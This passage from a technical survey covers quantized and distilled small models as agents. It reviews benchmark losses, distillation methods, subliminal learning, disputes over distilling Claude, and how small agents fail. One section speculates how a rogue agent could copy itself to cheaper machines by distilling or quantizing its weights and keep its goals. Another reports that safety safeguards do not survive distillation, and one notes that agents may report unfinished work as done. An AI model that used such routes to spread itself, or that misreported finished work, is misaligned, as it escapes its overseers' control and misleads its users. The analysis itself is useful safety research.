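Cui and colleagues found a much larger loss at 4 bits than the studies of bigger models did. They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on five agent benchmarks, including tool use, online shopping and web-style search questions. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered the average score by 7.2 to 7.5 points. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 53.5% to 46.4% at 4 bits and to 18.9% at 2 bits.

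Further training recovered most of the 4-bit loss. Cui and colleagues had the full-precision model correct the quantized model's failed runs, then trained the quantized model to make those corrections on its own. All three 4-bit models came within about a point of their originals. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B reached 43.0%, more than 10 points below the original. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-8B was already within a point of its original after about 32 GPU-hours of this training on Nvidia A100s, which a small company or a determined hobbyist could afford.

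*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the loss depends on the task. The researchers tested 15 models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 12 tasks. With 4-bit weights, scores for using tools and planning sequences of actions fell by 1% to 3%. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in what they call real-world applications, such as text adventures, a simulated science laboratory and practical tool use. Those tasks require the agent to act, observe the result and continue, while a planning test can score a plan that is never carried out.

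Compression did more damage when a model had to write JSON than when it could write plain text. Harnesses often use JSON, a structured format, for tool calls, and a misplaced bracket can make a call unreadable, while the same mistake in plain text would hardly matter.

Model size mattered too. On some tasks, 4-bit quantization cut the performance of Qwen2.5-3B by up to half, while Qwen2.5-32B lost nothing. Dong and colleagues suggest that spare capacity protects larger models. They calibrated every model on 128 passages of 512 tokens each, about 65,500 tokens in all. That is less text than the median context of a DeepSWE task, and none of it came from agent sessions, so a better method may lose less performance than their results show.

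In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) looked for the level of quantization at which small agents stop working altogether. The 67 tasks gave instructions in Polish, but the tools had English names and options. Prejzner ran three Polish-focused models at six levels of precision. Four of those levels appear below.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
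|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models' scores collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit files. The dip in Bielik-11B's score at 4 bits may be due to chance, because it wasn't statistically significant once Prejzner excluded near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons.

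The models failed in different ways at 2 bits. In 37 of its 64 failures, Bielik-11B gave a final answer without calling any tool, and in 15 of those it repeated the temperature from an example in its instructions. Bielik-Minitron-7B typically continued for several steps before failing. Bielik-11B therefore needs a harness that checks that it has called a tool before it answers, while one that stops agents from looping would prevent few of its failures.

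### Why the results differ

Reported losses from 4-bit quantization range from nothing measurable to 7 points or more. Part of the difference comes from the models and the quantization methods. According to Kim, Nvidia's NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original and came within 1.6 points of it on Terminal-Bench. NVFP4 uses a separate scale for every 16 weights, and Qwen3.8-27B is more than twice as large as any model that Cui and colleagues tested. Their models had also just gone through reinforcement learning on the kinds of tasks in the tests. Quantization may damage newly learned skills more easily, though Cui and colleagues didn't test this.

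Some studies that report no loss could easily have missed one. When Mehboob and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with AWQ, the share of problems it solved fell from 13.9% to 10.7%. The model lost nearly a quarter of its successes, but it had so few that the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop was also the largest among the models they tested, contrary to the pattern that Dong and colleagues found, so a large model isn't always safe from quantization loss.

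The main disagreement below 3 bits is that Kim's 2.5-bit file matched the original, while Prejzner found a collapse. The two results are hard to compare because file labels can understate the bits used. In Kim's table, Unsloth's "Q3" and "Q2" files average 3.80 and 2.85 bits per weight, because the software keeps some parts at higher precision. Prejzner's files come from the same family of formats, so the collapse may well have happened above 2.5 bits. If so, Kim's result depends on a better method, a larger model or both.

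Small errors in a test can also move the apparent threshold. In an early version of Prejzner's test, some correct answers had awkward decimals, and models that rounded an intermediate result were marked wrong. With those tasks included, performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner corrected them, the collapse seemed to start one step lower.

Another possible measure is how closely a compressed model imitates the original, but the usual test, which compares only the next token, is too lenient. In Unsloth's tests, heavily compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B chose the same next token as the original about 77% of the time, but agreement over 32 tokens was only about 8%. Different text isn't always worse, but Unsloth advises against using its 1-bit files of this model for tool calls because they loop, call tools endlessly or fail to call them.

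Much larger models seem to tolerate such compression better. Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8 Flash Next, which has 176 billion parameters, scored 54.0% on DeepSWE and a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8%, both higher than the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B. These are a vendor's results for its own files, and they don't show how much ability the larger models lost. But for someone with more memory than a 27-billion-parameter model needs, a heavily compressed larger model may be the better agent.

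## What distillation transfers from large models to small ones

Distillation trains a second, usually smaller model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. It can save far more memory than quantization, which keeps a model's parameters but stores them less precisely, because a student may have a hundredth as many parameters as its teacher. However, the student learns only part of what the teacher can do.

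### Ways to learn from a teacher

The most informative method is to match the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position training adjusts the student to reduce this loss, summed over the whole vocabulary:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives "folder", "directory" and "archive" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy loss is 1.02. It reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. From this one position, the student learns that "directory" is a reasonable second choice and that "archive" is a poor one.

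The trainer needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, and the two models normally need the same vocabulary. For a vocabulary the size of Qwen3.8-27B's, storing the list at 16 bits per number takes about half a megabyte for every token of text. Trainers can avoid storing the full list by keeping only the probabilities of the most likely tokens or by running both models side by side.

Training on written answers is simpler. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student learns to predict the teacher's text. If the teacher wrote "folder" and the student gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. That example doesn't show that the teacher would have written "directory" 30% of the time, so the student needs more text to learn the teacher's probabilities. The trainer needs only the teacher's text, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

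With either method, the student may train entirely on text that other authors wrote. When it later works alone, it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade them. In a common version, the teacher reads an attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token:

score = log of teacher's probability − log of student's probability

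If the student writes "archive" in the example above, the score is −1.10, and training makes that choice less likely. The student's attempts change as it learns, so the teacher has to keep running throughout training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out this difference from training on fixed text.

Anyone with enough hardware can use all these methods with an open-weight teacher. Customers of a closed model usually can't see its next-token probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues note in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), so they have to train on its written answers. Those answers may leave out some of the model's reasoning. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, partly to make transcripts less useful for training, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse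 of AI* (2026).

A customer of a closed model can still do a cruder kind of on-policy training by asking the model to grade the student's attempts. It is cruder because a grade for a whole answer is much less informative than a score for each token. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and those grades would supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

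### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts to imitate a closed model gave disappointing results. Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly public ChatGPT conversations and answers. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and adding more ChatGPT text didn't help. One answered a question about two machine-learning algorithms in ChatGPT's usual format of an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

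Imitating a narrow skill worked much better. Training a model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of factual questions about Wikipedia subjects brought its accuracy on such questions close to ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open models would improve more from better base models than from imitation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. R1 learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favors the attempts that earn a reward, such as one for a correct answer. DeepSeek-AI then generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model more than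 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
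| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The distilled 32B model outscored the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning alone on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. Even the distilled 7B model beat the 32B reinforcement learning model on both mathematics tests. Early in the project, DeepSeek-AI had tried reinforcement learning on a 7B and a 16B model, without meaningful gains on AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Small models can apparently use reasoning methods that they have trouble discovering through reinforcement learning.

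The study doesn't show why this distillation worked when the imitation of ChatGPT had failed. R1's text included its reasoning as well as its answers, so the students could learn the intermediate steps. The students were also better models to begin with, and they trained on more text. If every sample were as long as R1's average reasoning on competition mathematics, 8,793 tokens, the 800,000 samples would total 7 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as much as Gudibande and colleagues used. The true total may well be lower, since R1 writes less on easier questions.

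Training a 32B model once on 7 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter and token. A data-center GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 930 hours, so eight could finish in five days. A small company could afford that. Generating the 7 billion tokens of samples would take longer, 47 days at the 1,717 tokens per second that imec got from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four H200 GPUs.

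Better teachers and base models soon let smaller students nearly match larger, earlier ones. In Epoch AI's table of scores, an 8B student of R1's May 2025 version reached 61% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62% for the 32B student from January. Epoch AI estimated that year that the best models that could run on a single gaming GPU were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and distillation is probably one reason the lag was so short.

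### Gains beyond the training tasks

Evidence is mixed on whether distillation improves skills that the training text doesn't cover. The ChatGPT imitations improved only on tasks that were well represented in their data. Distilled reasoning seems to help with a wider range of tasks. On MMLU-Pro, an exam that includes subjects such as law and history, Epoch AI lists 70% for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-32B and 74% for the 32B model distilled from R1. For the 14B models, the scores are 64% and 74%. The 32B model's gain on GPQA Diamond was much larger, from 47% to 62%, perhaps because those questions depend more on working through a problem.

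Anthropic goes further, claiming from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help the student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about either. The proposed explanation is that general reasoning helps with nearly every task, which is plausible and fits the MMLU-Pro scores. But Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in stopping others from distilling its models.

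### Tool use and error recovery

DeepSeek-AI tested the models distilled from R1 on questions they could answer in one response, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would work as agents. Strong reasoning alone doesn't make a model good at practical programming. An earlier version of R1, trained only by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, scored 77.9% on AIME but 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing. DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model but without R1's reasoning training, scored 39.2% on AIME and 49.6% on Aider-Polyglot.

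Training on written answers is harder for agents because their mistakes affect everything that follows. Over 150 steps, even a student that rarely makes mistakes will probably make one. It is then in a situation that a more reliable teacher might never have reached, and the teacher's transcripts may not show how to recover. Successful runs in which the teacher made and corrected an error are therefore useful training data. On-policy training should be better still, because the teacher responds to the student's own errors.

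Cui and colleagues repaired 4-bit agents using corrections from the full-precision originals, which supports this. But this is the easiest possible case, since each student was a compressed copy of its teacher and only had to regain skills it had partly lost. A small model learning from a much larger one has to acquire skills it never had, and may lack the capacity for some of them.

AI companies' behavior suggests that agent skills transfer between different models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude that targeted programming agents and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also reports that in its tests, distillation greatly improved tool use, programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected,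 but it again gives no scores.

A teacher can also build practice environments and judge answers. Anthropic says Xiaomi, another Chinese company, used Claude for both, including to rebuild the software environments behind recorded programming sessions. A student can practice in such an environment by reinforcement learning, with tests to check its work, so it isn't limited to copying the teacher. Most developers combine several kinds of training, so small open models' scores on agent tasks don't show how much of their ability came from a teacher.

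### Students too small for their teachers

The strongest teacher isn't always the best one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula for how well a student learns to predict text. In outline:

student's loss = teacher's loss + gap

The gap between the student's loss and the teacher's depends on the student's parameter count, the number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. It shrinks towards zero as the student's parameters and training tokens increase without limit. For a student of fixed size and training length, however, the gap can grow as the teacher improves. If a better teacher's loss is 0.05 lower but the gap is 0.08 larger, the student's loss ends up 0.03 higher. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. In the formula, it depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the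 same amount of text.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size alone determines the best teacher size. The later results contradict this, because more training also changes which teacher is best. The survey of on-policy distillation describes the capacity gap as involving learning resources as well as parameter counts. A developer with a small student can therefore train it for longer or choose a weaker teacher.

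It is unclear how much this matters for agents. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well students predicted English web text, while R1's students learned to write out reasoning. The smallest of R1's students, with 1.5B parameters, was about 1/450 the size of R1 and still scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, so a very large difference in size doesn't make distillation useless. But all of R1's students had the same teacher, and the 1.5B model might have learned more from a weaker one.

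### How many facts fit

Facts are harder to compress than methods. One reasoning technique can help with thousands of problems, but a model has to store each unrelated fact separately. In experiments published in 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter:

capacity in bits = 2 × parameters

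At 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model could store at most 54 billion bits, or 6.75 GB. Identifying one of 65,536 equally likely answers takes 16 bits, so the model could hold at most about 3.4 billion such facts. A 1.5-billion-parameter student could hold about 190 million. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could hold about 350 billion, roughly a hundred times as many as the 27B model. If the 2-bit estimate is right, no distillation method could fit everything a teacher of that size might store into the 27B model.

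These figures are upper limits, because real training text repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others once, and a model also needs parameters for grammar, programming and reasoning. Quantization may lower the limit further. Kim's 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes 6.8 GB, almost exactly the calculated capacity for facts alone, so a model that held that many facts would have to lose some at 2 bits.

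The scores of models distilled from R1 are consistent with methods transferring more easily than facts. The 1.5B model scored 83.9% on MATH-500, not far below R1, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%. GPQA Diamond also requires difficult reasoning, so missing knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

Missing facts handicap an agent less than a chatbot, because the agent can look things up. The details of a programming project are in its files, and documentation may be online or on disk. However, reading this material takes time and space in the context window, and the agent has to know enough to realize that it should look.

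### Subliminal learning

A student can sometimes pick up a trait that its training text never mentions, an effect Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher has instructions to be obsessed with cats but writes only continuations of number sequences. The data contains no mentions of cats to remove, yet a student trained on it sometimes becomes fond of cats too. When asked for its favorite animal, it may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

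Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. A likely reason is that the instructions slightly change many of the teacher's probabilities, including those for numbers. If the student starts from the same parameters, learning to reproduce the altered number sequences also tends to move it towards the teacher's other behavior. In a model with different parameters, the numbers have no such connection to cats.

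The effect is most reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it results from LoRA, a training method that saves resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If so, a developer who trains all of a student's parameters has less reason to worry. But the paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it can't establish what caused the effect in the GPT models.

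### Whether a copy would keep its teacher's goals

A student model is likely to learn a goal that visibly shapes the teacher's transcripts. If the teacher always reports failed tests honestly, for example, the student will probably learn to do the same in similar situations. A goal that leaves no trace in the text could transfer only through something like subliminal learning, which seems unlikely when the teacher and student have different base models, as with R1 and its Qwen and Llama students. It is more plausible when a company trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's output, or when someone uses the original model to help repair a quantized copy.

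Safety behavior provides some evidence that distillation can lose important traits. Anthropic says that the safeguards against misuse of Claude don't transfer to models distilled from it. One reason is that some safeguards are separate software. When DeepSeek-AI tested R1 on prompts designed to get around its safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of them on its own and to 4.3% with a separate system screening the conversations. A student trained on R1's text, or a downloaded copy of R1 itself, comes without that system.

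A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a goal that an agent pursues through many steps and changing circumstances, so the number experiments are weak evidence that such a goal would survive distillation. If a rogue agent trained a small model on its transcripts so it could spread to cheaper machines, it couldn't rely on that model to share its goals. Quantizing its weights would preserve more of its behavior. It could also write its goals into the small model's instructions, although agents can lose instructions when they summarize a long context.

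### Disputes over distilling closed models

Companies routinely distill their own models, and many let others distill them too. The dispute is about large-scale copying from closed models against their owners' terms. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

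| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the responses for training.

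The totals overstate the amount of training text, because the companies also used Claude for research and to clean up data. An agent also needs many exchanges to complete one task. At 150 calls per task, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about a million complete tasks. That is still a large collection, given that the models distilled from R1 were trained on 800,000 samples.

The US government went further in a joint advisory published in September 2026, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 and seven months before GPT-5. The original R1 therefore could not have learned from either model, though later versions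 of DeepSeek's models could have.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said in July that it had. Randy Xia of Moonshot AI replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, implying that 15 days was too short to train a frontier model, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Fable had also been on sale for three days in June before Anthropic withdrew it and brought it back in July. Even so, the dates make it very unlikely that most of K3's training was based on Fable's output. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in a final round of training, which can take only days.

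Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot AI's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its original architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI criticized K3 in public but conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance, which carries some weight coming from a competitor. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. The September advisory repeated the accusation, and late that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can develop a strong base model itself and still use a competitor's answers to improve the model's skills as an agent.

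China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the American reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Neither reply addresses the specific claims about fraudulent accounts and forwarded requests. Outsiders can't easily check those claims because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own records.

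Closed models may become harder to distill. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. A cut of that size would reduce Alibaba's total to between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges, or roughly 10,000 to 100,000 agent tasks of 150 calls each. That could still be enough to teach a narrow skill, judging by the 6,000 examples that Gudibande and colleagues used. The defenses don't affect distillation from open-weight teachers such as Kimi K3.

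## How well small open models work as agents

Kim tested Qwen3.8-27B uncompressed, and it solved 44 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks (39%). The best frontier models solve 74% to 79%. In practice, one consumer graphics card can hold a quantized model of up to about 40 billion parameters. A model that fits on one card can therefore finish many long programming tasks, but it fails more than twice as often as the best frontier models.

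### Scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench

The table below compares small models with frontier models. The first four DeepSWE scores come from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that tracks published results. The next two rows come from Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-Max.

Two of the small models are November 2026 releases built on Qwen3.8-27B. DaisyRose-27B was given further reinforcement learning, and its scores appear in Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026). Bonsai 2.5 27B, described in KIberblick's *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026), has ternary weights and takes up only 5.9 GB.

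| Model | Score published by | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 79.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 77.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 74.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Datacurve | 74.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen | 73.0% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Qwen | 70.0% | 84.6% |
| DaisyRose-27B | RadixArk | 46.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen | 42.2% | 73.0% |
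| Qwen3.8-27B | Unsloth | 40.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Kim | 38.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | PrismML | 30.1% | 70.8% |
| Bonsai 2.5 27B | PrismML | 27.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 13.3% | 63.4% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | Qwen | – | 51.7% |

The fairest comparison on DeepSWE runs every model in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. With that harness, Qwen3.8-27B solved 40% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 74% and Gemini 4 Argon 78%.

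Qwen3.8-27B's score varies by 12 points on DeepSWE and 14 on Terminal-Bench, depending on who ran the test. DaisyRose's 4-point lead over its base model is therefore weak evidence that it is better, especially as RadixArk tested at two levels of precision and published the better result. The gap to frontier models on DeepSWE is about three times as large as the variation between testers.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gap with frontier models is only 12 to 16 points by Qwen's figures, partly because frontier models have little room left to improve. Terminal-Bench 4.1 is much harder. Qwen3.8-27B passes 5.6% of its tasks and DaisyRose passes 12.0%, according to Le Fil IA.

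The length of DeepSWE tasks helps to explain the large gap. A success rate of 39% over 150 steps corresponds to about one unrepaired error every 160 steps, and a rate of 74% to one every 500. At these error rates, the same two agents would complete a 15-step task 91% and 97% of the time. The estimate is rough, but small models do come closer to the frontier on shorter tasks. In a comparison published by the Ruby on Rails web framework's developers (2026), each model attempted 21 tasks three times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of runs, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 76%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, at 70%.

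### Other tests and other small models

Qwen3.8-27B is good at operating a computer through its screen. Qwen reports that it scored 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks, compared with 63.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older frontier model. It does worse on professional work. It scored 33.4% on JobBench and fully solved 20.4% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a difficult test for agents.

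Gemma 4 31B scored far below Qwen3.6-27B in the customer-service tests by Jang and colleagues, so it looks like a weaker agent even though it has more parameters.

Small MoE models generate text faster, and the better ones can do real programming. Raschka found in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses* that MoE models of about 30 billion parameters could solve challenging problems at roughly 40 tokens per second on a Mac or a DGX Spark. The much smaller Gemma 4 E2B couldn't solve them.

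Inkling 2 Mini, a newer MoE model from the American company Thinking Machines, shows how published scores can mislead. It has 26 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. According to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026), it beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published programming benchmarks and writes about 200 tokens per second on two RTX 3090s. But it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of practical programming because it read the code and didn't edit any files.

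### Reproducing known security flaws

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis et al., 2026) tested small models on a security task. Each agent received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to produce a file that crashed the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. This is much easier than breaking into a computer, because the agent doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to cause a crash, not take control of the computer.

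The test used ten tasks from a benchmark called CyberGym, including some that frontier agents usually solve and some they rarely do. Twelve versions of Qwen models attempted each task three times, using the Pi harness and one 96 GB workstation card. The agents had two hours per run and no internet access. They could submit any number of files, and after each one a server returned the program's output.

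The agents succeeded in 211 of the 360 runs. They solved six of the tasks in 85% of runs and the other four in 19%. The table shows the seven 16-bit versions and one 8-bit version.

| Model | Weights | Easier tasks solved, of 18 runs | Harder tasks solved, of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 GB | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 GB | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 GB | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (MoE) | 70 GB | 13 | 1 |
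| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (MoE) | 70 GB | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 GB | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 8-bit | 27 GB | 13 | 8 |

Two of the easier tasks were trivial, because even an empty file would crash the program. But the 4B model must also have succeeded in at least 8 of its 12 runs on the other four easier tasks. Neither the 4B nor the 9B model solved any of the harder tasks.

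A machine with less memory could have produced similar results. A 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights take up 14 GB, succeeded in 19 of 30 runs, one more than the 16-bit original.

Speed affected the scores too. The 16-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B ran out of time in seven of its 12 harder runs. The 8-bit version generated tokens nearly twice as fast, and two of its four additional successes needed more tokens than the 16-bit version could have generated in two hours. The MoE models succeeded in as many harder runs as the dense 27B models of the same generation and finished much sooner. For the Qwen3.6 pair, the median harder run took 10 minutes with the MoE model and 75 minutes with the dense one.

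In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failed ones, the agent identified the faulty function and explained what was wrong with it. The agents had more trouble building a file that reached the flaw. On one task, in 13 of the 36 runs the agent never got one detail of the file format right, so the program rejected every file it submitted. One of these agents submitted 243 different files, all with the same mistake, and repeated its reasoning almost word for word. Another agent made that mistake 27 times, then examined its file byte by byte, found the error and succeeded on the next try.

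Each model had only 12 harder runs, so a difference of one or two successes could be due to chance. All the models came from one family, and the study didn't include a frontier model for comparison. The results are still good evidence that a 27B model can do some demanding security work and that 4B and 9B models are much less capable of it.

### One company's experience with Qwen

*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) has no controlled tests, but it describes paid work on real systems. Ellis runs a small software company and bought a workstation card for about $12,000 to run Qwen3.6-27B at 8 bits.

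The model was most useful for confidential data that Ellis wouldn't send to an AI company. It reads diagnostic files from customers' systems and records of how they use products from Ellis's company. In one case, it helped show that a customer had been under-reporting its licenses by a factor of four to five for more than a year. The money the company recovered paid for the card.

Claude and Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) still did most of the company's programming. Ellis could give them a vague bug report, leave them to fix the bug and test the repair, and come back to a result worth reviewing. Qwen couldn't be trusted with such long tasks, even on the expensive card.

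Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 look fairly similar on SWE-bench Verified, where they scored 77.2% and 88.6%. On DeepSWE, Qwen reports 13.3% for the small model and 59.0% for Opus 4.8, which fits Ellis's experience much better. Ellis's account seems partly out of date, though, because Qwen3.8-27B, released two months later, solves about three times as many DeepSWE tasks as the model Ellis used.

### How small agents fail

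Loops are the most common complaint. Ellis describes two kinds. In one, the model repeats the same text. When Ellis asked for ideas for new commands, Qwen made some reasonable suggestions, then repeated them for half an hour while the card drew 600 watts. In the other, the agent reaches the limit of its ability and keeps trying instead of asking for help. Qwen once wrote a small program with bad indentation, corrupted the file while trying to repair it, and kept making it worse.

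Qwen suggests using a repetition penalty, but warns that a high value can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The penalty acts on repeated words, so it is unlikely to stop an agent that keeps trying slight variations of the same bad idea.

Small agents also lose track of what they have read. Ellis asked a 4-bit Qwen model to examine a computer "from every angle" and write a report. It began reading every file, filled its context, and then invented file names and tool calls. When Ellis asked the same model for a quick look at who used the machine and for what, the task fit in its context and the report was clear and accurate.

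In the vulnerability study, 17 runs ended because a command didn't return within ten minutes. On one task, the 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B usually set a time limit on its commands and continued when one expired. The 8-bit version set no time limits, and two of its three runs got stuck. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that quantization may disrupt precautions like time limits before it affects the model's reasoning. They have little evidence for this, and other models got stuck in the same way.

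Agents also stop before the work is done. Inkling 2 Mini's unedited files are an extreme case. Less obvious failures are more dangerous because unfinished work can look complete. Many of Qwen3.8-27B's failures on DeepSWE are near misses, so a user who believed the agent when it reported that it had finished would often get code that mostly but not fully worked.

Mistakes in analysis can be just as hard to notice. An earlier version of Qwen read 27.3K as 273,000, and Ellis caught the error only by checking the work closely. Another time, the model concluded that a customer was likely to leave because the customer had few functions (small programs that run on the company's platform), even though it ran them very often. In code reviews, Qwen reported timing bugs that didn't exist.

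### What can make up for a smaller model

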